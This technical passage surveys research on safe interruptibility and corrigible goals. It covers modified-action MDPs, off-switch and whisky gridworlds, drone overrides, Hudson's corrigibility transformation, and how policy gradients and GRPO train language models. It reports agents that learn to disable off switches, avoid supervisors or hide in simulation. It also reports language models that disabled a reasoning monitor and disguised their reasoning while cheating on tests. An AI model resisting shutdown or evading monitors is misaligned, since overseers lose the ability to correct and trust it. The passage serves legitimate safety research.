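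Empirical Sarsa converges only if its objective has a solution, and sometimes there is none. In one counterexample, with γ = 0.9, an agent can take a reward of 2 and stop, take −2 and stop, or take 1 and choose again. If its policy picks "choose again" with certainty, P_A replaces that action with the one that gives −2. If the policy picks it with any probability below 1, "choose again" is worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the agent should always pick it. But once it always does, the same action is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 and taking 2 is better, so no policy is stable.

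### Two ways of adapting

An agent can adapt to modifications in two ways. It can steer towards states where it will meet less interference, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch in advance. Langlois and Everitt call a tendency to learn this an adversarial state incentive. The agent can also change its current choice to avoid triggering the modification, for example by picking an action that a filter will let through. They call a tendency to learn this an adversarial policy incentive. Another example would be a network that learns to look harmless to a supervisor inspecting its activations.

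They derive both from influence diagrams, graphs in which arrows show what affects what. A learner has a reason to respond to P_A only if P_A affects the reward by two routes, one through the learned policy and one that bypasses it. If the routes meet before the policy's route passes through a state, the agent can gain by changing its current choice. If they meet at or after a state, it can gain by changing which states it reaches.

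| Objective | Algorithm in the experiments | Steers towards states with less interference? | Changes its current choice to avoid the modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | UH-CMA-ES, an evolution strategy | yes | yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | no | no |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | no | no |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |

*Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model with the override of an action as a chance event between the agent's decision and the next state, and notes that an agent that ignores how overrides work will generally do worse. Q-learning leaves an off switch alone because it does not maximise the reward it actually receives.

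### The Off-Switch and Whisky-Gold experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in two small grid worlds that Leike and colleagues designed in 2017. In both, the agent moves one cell at a time, loses 1 point per step and earns 50 points for reaching a goal. An episode lasts at most 100 steps.

In Off-Switch, the agent must pass through a narrow corridor to reach the goal. When it enters a certain cell there, an interruption stops it half the time and holds it until the episode ends. The agent can prevent this by first taking a detour to step on a button. Suppose the direct route takes 7 steps, the detour adds 4, and there is no discounting. The direct route earns 43 without an interruption and −100 with one, for an average of −28.5. The route over the button always earns 39. An agent that maximises its reward will therefore disable the switch. An agent that ignores interruptions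 compares 43 with 39 and takes the direct route, which is what the designers want.

In Whisky-Gold, a flask of whisky stands between the agent and a gold coin, which is the goal. Drinking the whisky earns 5 points but makes most of the agent's later moves random. Here the designers want the agent to take this effect into account and walk around the flask.

To simplify learning, Langlois and Everitt added a cell to Off-Switch where the interrupted agent waits, so that interruptions depend only on the agent's current position. They also shrank the Whisky-Gold grid from 6 × 3 cells to 4 × 2. After the agent drinks the whisky, a random move replaces its choice 90% of the time. The random move goes left or down with probability 0.4 each and right or up with probability 0.1 each, so it mostly leads away from the gold.

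The paper's figure captions give 15 training runs per algorithm and its results table gives 100 million steps, but its appendix gives 10 runs of 10 million steps. Langlois's code released with the paper, *MAMDP Experiments*, sets the number of runs to 10 in both environments, which supports the appendix's run count.

| Algorithm | Off switch | Whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | leaves it alone | drinks it |
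| Virtual Sarsa | leaves it alone | drinks it |
| Empirical Sarsa | disables it | walks around it |
| UH-CMA-ES | disables it | walks around it |

No algorithm behaves as the designers want in both environments. Two leave the off switch alone but drink the whisky, and the other two avoid the whisky but disable the switch. According to the appendix, each algorithm's final policies were consistent across runs. In Off-Switch, though, some Virtual Sarsa runs moved back and forth between strategies during training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to the fixed learning rate of 0.1 they used there.

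Suppose the whisky flask is next to the starting cell and the gold is two cells beyond the flask. The straight route takes 3 steps and would earn 50 + 5 − 3 = 52 if the agent stayed sober. The way around takes 5 steps and earns 45. After drinking, an agent that always chooses "right" moves right with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 and left with probability 0.36. Ignoring moves up and down, it needs about 49 steps on average to get from the flask to the gold, so the straight route earns about 5. Q-learning still values the straight route at 52 and the way around at 45, so the agent learns to take the route through the whisky.

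### Action modification or state transition

Whether Q-learning makes this mistake depends on which action the training program records when the executed action differs from the chosen one.

Suppose a drunk agent chooses "right" but stumbles left. If the program records "left", the stumble is an action modification. The agent correctly learns that moving left leads away from the gold, and its estimate for "right" stays high because the program updates that estimate only when the agent actually moves right. If the program records "right", the stumble is a state transition, in which the environment responds to the choice of "right" by moving the agent left. The estimate for "right" after drinking then falls, which lowers the value of drinking, and the Q-learning agent learns to walk around the flask.

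The same choice has the opposite effect in Off-Switch. When the interruption overrides "left" with "up", the agent bumps into a wall and stays where it is. Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, and it ignored the off switch, as the theory predicts. To get this result, they had to change their program to update the estimate for "up" instead of "left". If the program had recorded "left", half of all attempts to go left would have ended in a long wait, and pressing the button would have looked better.

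| Action the program records | Q-learning in Off-Switch | Q-learning in Whisky-Gold |
|---|---|---|
| the executed one (action modification) | leaves the switch alone | drinks the whisky |
| the chosen one (state transition) | disables the switch | avoids the whisky |

The experiments cover the first row. The second row follows from the theory, because recording the chosen action turns the problem into an ordinary MDP, for which Q-learning finds the best policy. Langlois and Everitt make this argument for the whisky experiment, and it also applies to the off-switch one.

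A designer who can code each event separately can therefore get the desired behaviour in both environments by treating the interruption as an action modification and the drunkenness as a state transition. The agent's experience doesn't determine which coding is right, so the designer has to judge whether the agent should plan around an event, such as the lasting effects of a drink, or disregard it, such as an interruption by a supervisor who may not be there later.

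Langlois and Everitt limit this recoding to cases where P_A depends on the policy only through π(s), its output in the current state, since a transition function takes only a state and an action as input. Their third environment does not qualify, because a supervisor there simulates the agent's policy in one situation before deciding whether to let it act in another. For policies that choose at random, the condition has to be stricter than their wording suggests. The modification may depend on the action drawn, but not on the policy's action probabilities.

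### Where policy gradients belong

Langlois and Everitt test a policy-gradient algorithm only in an appendix, and it behaves unlike all the algorithms they analyse in the main part of their paper. The task is a slot machine with three arms that pay 1, 0 and −1. The modification reverses the agent's preferences by making each arm's probability proportional to exp(−3π(a)), so an agent that always chooses the best arm gets it only about 2% of the time.

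Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best arm and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy learned to choose the worst arm 65% of the time and earned 0.55. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, split its choices almost evenly between the best and the middle arm and earned −0.54, less than any other algorithm. Langlois and Everitt leave an exact account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

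So a policy gradient does not maximise reward under every modification. It probably fails here because its formula assumes that the policy's own probabilities produced the actions, while the modification depends on those probabilities in a way the formula leaves out.

Most overrides are simpler. Suppose the executed action a depends only on the state and on the action b that the policy drew, with probability K(a|s, b). The probability of a complete run is then a product of three kinds of factor:

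$$\prod_t \pi_\theta(b_t \mid s_t)\, K(a_t \mid s_t, b_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Only the first kind depends on the weights θ, so the others drop out of the gradient of the logarithm, as in Lambert's derivation for ordinary MDPs. An update that credits the chosen actions with the return of the whole run therefore follows, on average, the gradient of the reward-maximisation objective, which is the return that the agent earns with the overrides in force. Like evolution strategies, the method may get stuck at a local optimum, but it gives the agent the same two incentives to avoid interference.

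Q-learning avoids these incentives because it never uses the whole outcome. After one step, it replaces the rest of the run with an estimate that assumes the agent can choose freely. A policy gradient with final outcomes has no such estimate, so any reward lost to an interruption lowers the return. Leike and colleagues noticed an intermediate case in Rainbow, which normally adds up the rewards of several steps before using an estimate. They turned this off because an agent that used three steps quickly learned to avoid the whisky. GRPO uses the outcome of the complete answer.

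Experimental evidence on the off switch is limited but consistent with the argument. Leike and colleagues trained A2C, a policy-gradient method with a learned value function, for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button that disables the interruption.

A designer cannot fix this by recoding the override. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) studied safety filters that replace a dangerous command with the closest safe one. For a class of policy-gradient methods that includes A2C, they prove that treating the filter as part of the environment leads to the same updates at every step as treating it as part of the policy, if both start from the same weights.

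The proof works because these methods estimate the value of states, not actions. The advantage is built from terms of the form $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which contain no action, so it is the same whichever action the program records. Both versions also adjust the probability of the command that the policy proposed before the filter changed it. The equivalence does not hold for deterministic policies, which usually rely on action values. Markgraf and colleagues leave out PPO's additional modifications, so their proof does not cover GRPO, which borrows from PPO. But GRPO has no action values either, and the same reasoning suggests that recoding would not protect it.

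Designers of safety filters often want the agent to learn to avoid being overridden. When a filter replaces many dangerous commands with the same safe one, they all earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't indicate which command was closest to being safe. Designers commonly subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. This trains the agent to avoid commands that trigger the filter, much as the takeover penalty did for the navigation robot.

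### Temporary overrides of a drone

Conrad and colleagues used the modified-action model to study drones that a pilot or an automatic safety system briefly takes over. Because the drone's policy relies on a memory of past observations, P_A depends on that history rather than the current state. In the simulation, the drone crosses a 20-by-20-metre square at constant speed and steers around ten moving aircraft, but it can track at most three of them at a time.

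They trained the policies with PPO for five million steps. The share of episodes with an override rose from zero to half, and each override lasted between 5 and 20 steps. On overridden steps, they set the policy's advantage to zero, so that commands the drone had not executed were neither reinforced nor discouraged. They still trained the value function on every step.

As in the two-state example, leaving out the forced steps does not make a policy gradient indifferent to overrides. But the overrides in training began at random times, and the drone had almost no influence over whether one happened. The study therefore doesn't test whether a policy gradient learns to avoid interruptions. It measures a different harm, which appears after the drone regains control.

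To isolate that harm, Conrad and colleagues ran each flight twice with the same starting conditions and random seed, once with an override and once without. They ran 500 pairs for each combination of supervisor, starting time and duration. In a simulator, they could observe how an interrupted flight would have gone without the override, which a learner in the real world never sees. They excluded pairs with a collision during the override or within 15 steps after it, to avoid blaming the policy for a supervisor's mistakes.

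With a standard memory, about 15% of interrupted drones later collided although their uninterrupted twins did not, and about 23% failed to reach a destination that their twins reached. The three redesigned networks, which receive the policy's last proposed command and a signal showing whether something overrode it, reduced these figures to 4–6% and 7–14%.

Part of the damage comes from the drone's memory. When Conrad and colleagues copied an interrupted drone's memory into its uninterrupted twin, without changing the twin's position or current observation, later collisions rose by 4.6%. Clearing the memory after an override was worse, because it also removed useful information about the traffic.

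One long override did more harm than several short ones. In tests comparing them, after a single override of 20 steps, about 48% of drones failed while their twins succeeded. The share was about 30% after four overrides of 5 steps, and about 35% after three overrides of 10 steps, although these left the drones without control for 30 steps in total.

The redesigned networks also helped when a person took over. Each network was tested on 40 interrupted flights. The share that failed when the matching uninterrupted flight succeeded fell from about 65% with the standard network to between 21% and 25% with the redesigned ones. The test used a single operator and a simplified simulation, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The benefit also depended on what triggered the override. When a supervisor always stepped in as soon as another aircraft came too close, the network that kept a separate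 memory for interruptions performed only slightly better than the standard one.

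## A definition of interruptible goals that needs only one step

In the 2016 and 2021 theorems, interruptibility depends on the learning rule. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) instead defines interruptibility as a property of the goal, regardless of how the agent learned to pursue it. The definition compares the best actions at a single choice, and it applies even if the agent makes only one choice.

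### Four properties of a goal

A goal here is a pair G = (R, γ) of a reward function and a discount factor. The reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on the state, the action and the next state. Hudson includes the agent's current goal in the state, so a goal update is a transition to a state with a different goal. Shutdown counts as an update that gives the agent the goal of shutting down immediately. The definition covers only updates made through designated channels, such as a button that the developer installed, so an agent may still resist a stranger who tampers with it.

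Let A*(s; P) be the set of actions that an optimal policy might choose in state s when the transition probabilities are P.

- A goal is **myopic** if γ = 0, so that only the reward for the current action counts.
- A goal is **corrigible** if A*(s; P) = A*(s; P_C) in every state. P_C is a changed version of P in which designated updates leave the agent's goal as it was. The equality must hold whichever set of states the change applies to.
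- A goal is **interruptible** if A*(s; P) = A*(s; P_I). P_I can also change how the current action turns out when an update arrives, but it equals P wherever no update can take effect.
- A goal is **non-consequentialist** if nothing that happens after a choice affects how much the choice is worth. For a myopic goal, this means that R(s, a, s′) is the same for every s′.

Hudson added the definition of an interruptible goal in a revision of August 2026. Interruptibility is stricter than corrigibility. For example, a robot might have a myopic goal that earns it a reward if the box it is carrying arrives. This goal is corrigible because the robot has no reason to resist a change to its later goals, but it is not interruptible because the robot has a reason to prevent someone from stopping it halfway, if they can.

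The earlier paper *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents* (Armstrong, 2016) used these terms differently, with "corrigibility" meaning safe changes to an agent's values and "interruptibility" meaning safe changes to its policy.

### Building an interruptible goal

Most myopic goals are of little use for long tasks. Hudson's construction turns an ordinary long-term goal G into a myopic one that leads to the same behaviour. The construction requires that R does not itself reward the agent for keeping its goal.

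1. The designer lets the agent refuse updates at no cost. Each action a now comes in two versions: a₀ refuses any designated update that arrives during the action, and a₁ accepts it.
2. The designer sets the discount factor to 0 and uses the long-term value of an action under the original goal, Q_G(s, a), as its immediate reward.
3. Both versions of an action receive the value of the refusing one, Q_G(s, a₀).
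4. Accepting earns a small bonus δ, whether or not an update arrives.

The new goal has γ = 0 and the reward

$$R_C(s, a_i, s') = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[i = 1]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses.

Hudson's first gridworld adapts the off-switch world of Leike and colleagues. The goal is worth 32 points, the discount factor is 0.95, and the bonus δ is 8. A tile on the way to the goal shuts the agent down 90% of the time unless the agent first presses a button that disables the tile. We can make this a single choice by treating each route as one action, and we assume that the direct route takes 7 moves and the button route takes 11. Without a shutdown, the direct route is worth 32 × 0.95⁶ ≈ 23.5 and the button route is worth 32 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 19.2. With the tile active, the agent reaches the goal by the direct route only 10% of the time, so that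 route is worth about 2.4 on average.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| direct route, refuse shutdown | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| direct route, accept shutdown | 2.4 | 31.5 |
| press the button, refuse shutdown | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| press the button, accept shutdown | 19.2 | 27.2 |

Under the original goal, the best action is to take the direct route and refuse, because the detour has no benefit when refusing carries no penalty. The new goal still favors the direct route but makes accepting better than refusing.

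The free refusal is essential. An agent that must accept every shutdown would compare 2.4 with 19.2 and press the button. It would make the same choice if γ were 0 and these two values were its immediate rewards.

Hudson proves that the new goal is both corrigible and interruptible. Until the first designated update signal, an agent with this goal also earns as much under the original goal as it would by pursuing that goal directly, provided the environment does not otherwise react to the agent's goal. Accepting is worth δ more than refusing even if the estimate of Q_G is poor, because both versions of an action use the same estimate. But the detour to disable the button must lower the agent's reward, because otherwise the two routes would tie and the agent might press the button anyway.

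A further drawback is that, to learn what happens after a refusal, the agent must sometimes actually refuse during training. In the blog post *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson conjectures that the frequency of refusals could fall to zero over time. The 2016 theorems similarly require the agent to ignore some stop signals so that it keeps exploring.

### Paying the reward before the action

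The reward R_C does not depend on the next state, so the designer can give this reward after the agent selects an action but before the agent carries it out. Stopping the action halfway then cannot take the reward away.

This timing also addresses a flaw in an older proposal, utility indifference, which gives an agent the same utility for shutting down as it expects from continuing. Such an agent can gain by manipulating its own beliefs so that, just before shutdown, it expects a very high utility. Hudson's rewards are also predictions, but the designer calculates them before the agent acts, using the unaltered value network. An action that made the network always predict 1,000 would therefore earn nothing extra, whereas it would earn 1,000 if the designer calculated the reward afterwards.

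Hudson proves a similar result for an agent that has mistakenly learned to value states differently depending on its goal in them. This agent still has no incentive to change its own goal, because any change comes too late to affect the reward.

### Why an interruptible goal must ignore consequences

Hudson also shows that, under a condition on the available actions, every interruptible goal is non-consequentialist. The proof assumes that a goal is interruptible but still depends on results, and derives a contradiction.

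For example, suppose one action leads to results worth 10 on average and another to results worth 8, and an update arrives during each action half the time. At first the update does not affect the result. If the update's effect then changes so that interrupting the first action leads to a result worth 6, that action's average falls to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, and both actions are optimal. The set of best actions has changed, so the goal was not interruptible. If the reward depended only on the choice of action, changing the update's effect could not change the reward.

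The proof needs the condition because interruptions may be too rare to close the gap. If an update arrived only 1% of the time and the worst result was worth 0, the first action's average reward could fall only to 9.9. The condition ensures there is a second action for which changing what updates do can make the two actions' rewards equal. For goals with γ above 0, the proof adds the value of the next state to the immediate reward and then treats the goal as myopic.

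A goal can fail to be interruptible even when its reward does not depend on the actual result. The agent that must accept every shutdown can receive its reward before acting, but that reward is a prediction that already accounts for the likely shutdown, so the agent presses the button. An interruptible goal needs a reward that neither an interruption nor the prospect of one can change.

### The experiments

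In the first gridworld experiment, Hudson used two shutdown tiles, one designated and one not, each with its own button. The agent was supposed to disable only the undesignated tile and accept shutdown from the designated one. Hudson gave the neural networks 512 episodes of practice on good routes, then trained them for 1,024 episodes, and repeated this with 64 random seeds.

Agents trained on the new goal accepted the designated shutdown in 89% of runs with both tiles active and in 92% with the undesignated tile already off. The signal came only 90% of the time, so they accepted nearly every signal. No other version accepted the shutdown in more than 10% of runs. Agents that could not refuse shutdown pressed the designated button in 63% and 80% of runs, as the calculation above predicts.

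Another version received 128 points for accepting shutdown, four times the value of the goal, but accepted in only 9% of runs. An agent that maximised this reward would have accepted, so the agents had not learned the best policy in the time available. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the incentive itself.

In the second experiment, agents earned a point for each fruit they picked. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. Agents with the new goal accepted updates 95–98% of the time, depending on how much fruit there was, compared with about 5% for standard agents. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well when fruit was plentiful (96%) but less well when it was scarce (74%). Agents that could not refuse updates learned to avoid supervised fruit, picking 0.33 pieces of it per episode when fruit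 was plentiful, compared with 7.8 for standard agents.

The third experiment used three language models and 64 programming problems whose tests no correct program could pass. Hudson told the models to cheat and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning. In one prompt, Hudson told them to pass the tests without getting caught and gave them a command that disabled the monitor. In another, Hudson gave them the same command but told them to act as though they would use it, without actually doing so.

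| Model | Disabled the monitor, ordinary goal | Disabled the monitor, new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 100% | 0% |

Kimi-K2.5 also tried to disguise its reasoning in 46.6% of cases with the ordinary goal and in 0.2% with the new one. Its rate of successful cheating stayed above 90%, so the new prompt did not make it worse at the task.

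Hudson changed only the prompts and did not train the models. The abstract of the conference version of *Corrigibility Transformation* describes the goals as "applied at the prompt level". The second prompt told the models not to disable the monitor, so the drop mainly shows that they follow instructions. The reduction in disguised reasoning is more interesting because the prompt did not explicitly forbid such reasoning. Neither result shows what a model would learn from rewards built this way.

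### Hudson's objection to the 2016 approach

Hudson objects that the 2016 approach works only if the state leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. The blog post adds that the theorems keep interruptions out of the state "more or less by fiat". On this view, Q-learning is indifferent to interruptions only because the agent has an incomplete model of the world and does not understand its own situation.

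But the theorems allow the agent to be aware of the signal. Orseau and Armstrong's initiation function depends on the history, which can include a stop message that the agent has observed. Their theorem for an ideal agent does not exclude environments where the signal is visible.

A better explanation is that the indifference comes from the objective. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the 2016 algorithms optimise "a hypothetical objective that ignores how interruption affects future behavior". A Q-learning agent can therefore observe many stop signals and still be indifferent to them. Langlois and Everitt describe the choice of objective as a way to "intentionally blind agents" to parts of their environment, but this blindness concerns what the agent optimises, not what it can observe.

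Hudson's construction uses a similar idea, since an agent that accepts an update receives reward as if it had refused. But Hudson's agent can actually refuse, so training can check the predictions against what happens when it does.

The objection is stronger for agents that plan ahead. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, points out that the 2016 method only changes what an agent learns after an actual interruption. It does not help with an AI that foresees being switched off and, because it cares about future outcomes, wants to prevent that. Such an AI would also have no reason to preserve the code that makes it interruptible.

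### One step is not enough for language models

When the whole answer is one action, a language model's goal is myopic, because no later reward remains to discount. This is not enough to make RLVR interruptible, because the verifier checks the answer as delivered, after any interruption has cut it short or changed it. In Hudson's notation, the delivered answer is part of the next state s′, so the goal is consequentialist. RLVR would be interruptible if the reward depended only on the answer the model chose.

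Suppose a model can either work through a problem, which gives the right result 90% of the time, or guess, which is right 60% of the time. If an operator stops half of the worked answers before the result appears, worked answers earn an average reward of 0.45 and guesses earn 0.6. Training then favours guessing, although working through the problem is better without interruptions. The model therefore learns to avoid the operator even though it makes only one choice.

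The single step does help with changes made after the verifier has scored the answer. Replacing the model's weights then cannot affect the reward for that answer, so the model cannot increase that reward by preventing the replacement.

To make the goal interruptible as well, a developer would have to reward each answer by its predicted score without the interruption, which is 0.9 for working through the problem and 0.6 for guessing. A commenter on Hudson's post objected that developers now train language models with policy gradients, which do not need action values. Hudson replied that a network could estimate the value of the text before and after the tokens that make up an action. A developer who uses GRPO would have to add such a network.

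## One toy answer under both models: which model the theorems need

The choice between a worked answer and a guess can also be modeled in the token-level MDP. In that model, the operator's stop comes between two actions, and Q-learning and Sarsa learn different things from it. They cannot differ in this way when the whole answer is a single action.

### An answer with two routes

Suppose the first token of an answer is either "short" or "long". "Short" leads to the guess, which has a 60% chance of being right, and "long" leads to the worked solution, which has a 90% chance if the language model completes it. After "long", the next action is either "finish", which stands for all the remaining tokens of the solution, or "stop", which ends the answer without a result. Without interruptions, the language model would always choose "finish", but an operator forces "stop" half the time. There is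 no discounting.

In the terms of the 2016 theorems, the base policy finishes, the interruption policy stops, and θ is 0.5. Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa all reach the same values for the second step: 0.9 for "finish" and 0 for "stop". Each estimate changes only when the answer actually continues that way, so the operator's stops do not lower the estimate for "finish". The rules differ in how they value "long":

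- Q-learning uses the better of the two next actions, so "long" is worth 0.9.
- Safe Sarsa uses the action that the base policy would choose. This is "finish", so "long" is again worth 0.9.
- Sarsa uses the action that really comes next, so "long" is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45.

A policy gradient based on final outcomes credits "long" with the verifier's reward at the end of the answer, which also averages 0.45. It has no estimate for the second step.

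Suppose GRPO trains the language model on groups of 40 answers, 20 by each route. In a typical group, 12 of the short answers are right. The operator stops 10 of the long ones, and 9 of the other 10 are right. The mean reward is 0.525 and the standard deviation is about 0.5, so "short" has an average advantage of +0.15 and "long" of −0.15. Without the operator, 18 of the long answers would be right and "long" would have an average advantage of +0.35. The stops reverse the direction of training here, and do so whenever θ exceeds one third, because 0.9 × (1 − θ) is then less than 0.6.

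The training program could instead treat the stop as something the environment does, and record "finish" whenever the language model chose it. "Finish" would then get no reward half the time, so its value would fall to 0.45. Every method passes that value back to "long".

| Method | Value of "long" if the program records the forced "stop" | Value of "long" if the program records the chosen "finish" |
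|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Safe Sarsa | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Sarsa | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Policy gradient on final outcomes | 0.45 | 0.45 |

### The same answer as a single choice

As a contextual bandit, the problem has three actions: the guess, the finished solution and the unfinished solution, worth 0.6, 0.9 and 0. The operator replaces the finished solution with the unfinished one half the time. The episode ends after the answer, so the update has no next action to value. Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa all become the same rule:

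$$Q(x, y) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(x, y) + \alpha\, r$$

The estimate for the finished solution now depends only on which answer the program credits. If the program credits the executed answer, the estimate changes only when the verifier receives a finished solution, and it settles at 0.9. If the program credits the chosen answer, the estimate settles at 0.45. So when the program credits executed answers, the stops don't change the values ordinary Sarsa learns in the bandit, although they do over two steps.

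This agrees with Langlois and Everitt's finding that Sarsa allows for overrides at later steps but ignores them at the current one. Their third environment has a step before any override and a step where an override can occur. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and then whether to do it properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. But before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy would exploit the flaw in reality, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent gets a reward of −3.

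In all 100 training runs, Sarsa learned to choose the simulation, where there is no supervisor. Its policy for reality was still to exploit the flaw, even though the supervisor would abort the task. That choice is the last one in the episode, so no earlier estimate is involved and the override does not affect what Sarsa learns about it, as in the bandit.

Crediting the executed answer does not help a policy gradient, because it adds up updates instead of averaging over the times an answer occurred, as a value estimate does. The finished solution occurs half as often as the language model chooses it, so with a zero baseline its updates add up to half as much, which is again 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A nonzero baseline also biases the update, because the policy alone did not produce these answers.

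One possible correction weights each answer by its probability under the base policy divided by its probability under the interrupted policy. The finished solution then gets weight 1/0.5 = 2, the forced unfinished one gets weight 0, and the average for "long" returns to 0.9. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* mentions this type of correction, off-policy Monte Carlo, and warns that problems remain. In *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies*, Armstrong found that such a learner can miss the correct values even if every possible episode occurs infinitely often, although it reaches them under certain conditions.

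The toy example also has a more practical difficulty, because the 2016 definition requires θ to approach 1, and the weight, 1/(1 − θ), then grows without limit. At θ = 0.99, one long answer in a hundred survives and gets a weight of 100. The standard deviation of the weighted reward rises from about 1 at θ = 0.5 to more than 9 at θ = 0.99. The designer also has to know θ to calculate the weight.

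The theorems therefore distinguish Q-learning from Sarsa only in the token-level MDP or another model with at least two successive choices. In a bandit, the only question left is which answer the program credits. The learner must also estimate the value of an earlier choice from the value of a later one, which GRPO does not do under either model.

### Why a plain policy gradient is the same in both models

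The logarithm turns the product of an answer's token probabilities into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here T is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token t. The answer "77" has token probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, whose logarithms are −0.223, −0.105 and −0.051. They add up to −0.380, the logarithm of 0.684.

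The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Multiplying both sides by the reward minus a baseline b(x) gives

$$\big(r(x,y)-b(x)\big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(r(x,y)-b(x)\big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The left side is the bandit's update for one answer. The right side is the token-level update, because with a single reward at the end and no discounting, the return from every token is r(x, y). The two updates are equal for each sampled answer, so their averages are equal. If the baseline varies from token to token, as it does with a value network, the two updates differ for a single answer, but their averages are still equal as long as the baseline for a token does not depend on which token the language model chose at that position.

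In the toy example, let p be the probability of "long". With the operator, the average reward is 0.45p + 0.6(1 − p), which falls by 0.15 as p goes from 0 to 1. Without the operator, it rises by 0.3. The whole-answer and token-by-token models give the same slopes, so treating the answer as one action or many does not change what a plain policy gradient learns from the stops.

Standard GRPO differs slightly from this formula because it averages over the length of each answer. Lambert attributes this averaging to common programming practice, not to a formal derivation of the loss. In code, he distinguishes the two views by how the program computes advantages. In the bandit view, it computes one advantage per answer and copies it to every token, while in the token-level view it computes a separate advantage for each token.

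### Where training practice differs

**Learned critics.** Developers usually train a critic, such as PPO's value network, to match observed returns. In the toy example, it would learn a value of 0.45 for the text after "long", since half of those answers end in a forced stop. Using this estimate in place of the final outcome reduces noise but does not change the average update.

A critic trained only on answers that the operator left alone would instead learn 0.9. Training it this way is sound here because the operator stops long answers at random. Whether it helps depends on how much the advantage relies on the critic. PPO usually mixes critic estimates and final outcomes with a parameter λ, which runs from 0 (use only the critic's estimate for the next state) to 1 (use only the outcome). Lambert's example code sets λ to 0.95. If the stop comes right after the first token, "long" is then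 worth 0.9 − 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.4725, which is hardly an improvement. If the stop comes 100 tokens later, the factor 0.95 becomes 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, and "long" is worth almost 0.9. The tokens just before the stop would still be penalized heavily. These figures assume a perfect critic.

**Probability ratios.** Training programs often take several gradient steps on the same batch of answers. The first step changes the token probabilities, so PPO and GRPO multiply each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Once the ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update, the token receives no further gradient from that batch.

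Suppose a correct answer has three tokens with ratios of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.9, and the upper limit is 1.2. GRPO drops the first token from the update. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a variant of GRPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. Here it is about 1.1, so GSPO keeps all three tokens. The two methods therefore train on different tokens of the same answer, but neither restores the reward lost to a stop.

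Some training programs also reward partial progress. Suppose the worked solution earns 0.4 for a correct set-up, immediately after "long", and a further 0.5 on average for the finished result. Its expected reward is still 0.9 without the operator, but with the operator it is now 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, which is higher than the guess's. A bandit can represent the total reward but not when each part arrives, and that timing determines how much reward a stop can remove.

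**Several turns with tools.** A language model working as an agent writes some text, calls a tool, reads the result and continues. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, models this as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent sees only part of the environment's state. An action is the complete text of one turn, and the next state depends on what the tool or web page returns. Runs are often 10 to 100 turns long. In one reported software-repair setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

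Treating such a multi-turn run as one action no longer works well, because the language model sees earlier results before deciding what to write in later turns. The theorems' distinction between Q-learning and Sarsa could apply to whole turns, which involve far fewer choices than individual tokens. A policy gradient on the final outcome would still include the lost reward.

### Is the token-level MDP only a bandit?

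Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that two assumptions turn the token-level MDP used for reasoning models into a contextual bandit. First, the state is only the list of actions so far, so writing a token extends the answer but does not move through an environment. Second, the reward comes at the end, and training spreads it evenly over all tokens. On this view, each whole answer is an arm of the bandit, and its tokens are only the steps in building it.

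They support this with a derivation. They drop GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original language model and assume that the probability ratios stay within their limits. What remains is an update that makes the tokens of right answers more probable and those of wrong answers less probable. If a share p of the answers is right, GRPO's weights are

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \;\text{ for right answers}, \qquad -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} \;\text{ for wrong answers}$$

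Supervised fine-tuning means training a language model to imitate given texts. Samineni and colleagues conclude that GRPO is close to repeated fine-tuning on the language model's own answers, which the verifier sorts into texts to imitate and texts to avoid. They tested a version that gives right and wrong answers equal weight, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Countdown, a task of reaching a target number by arithmetic.

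| Language model and test | GRPO | Fine-tuning on right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9% | 55.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7% | 37.9% |
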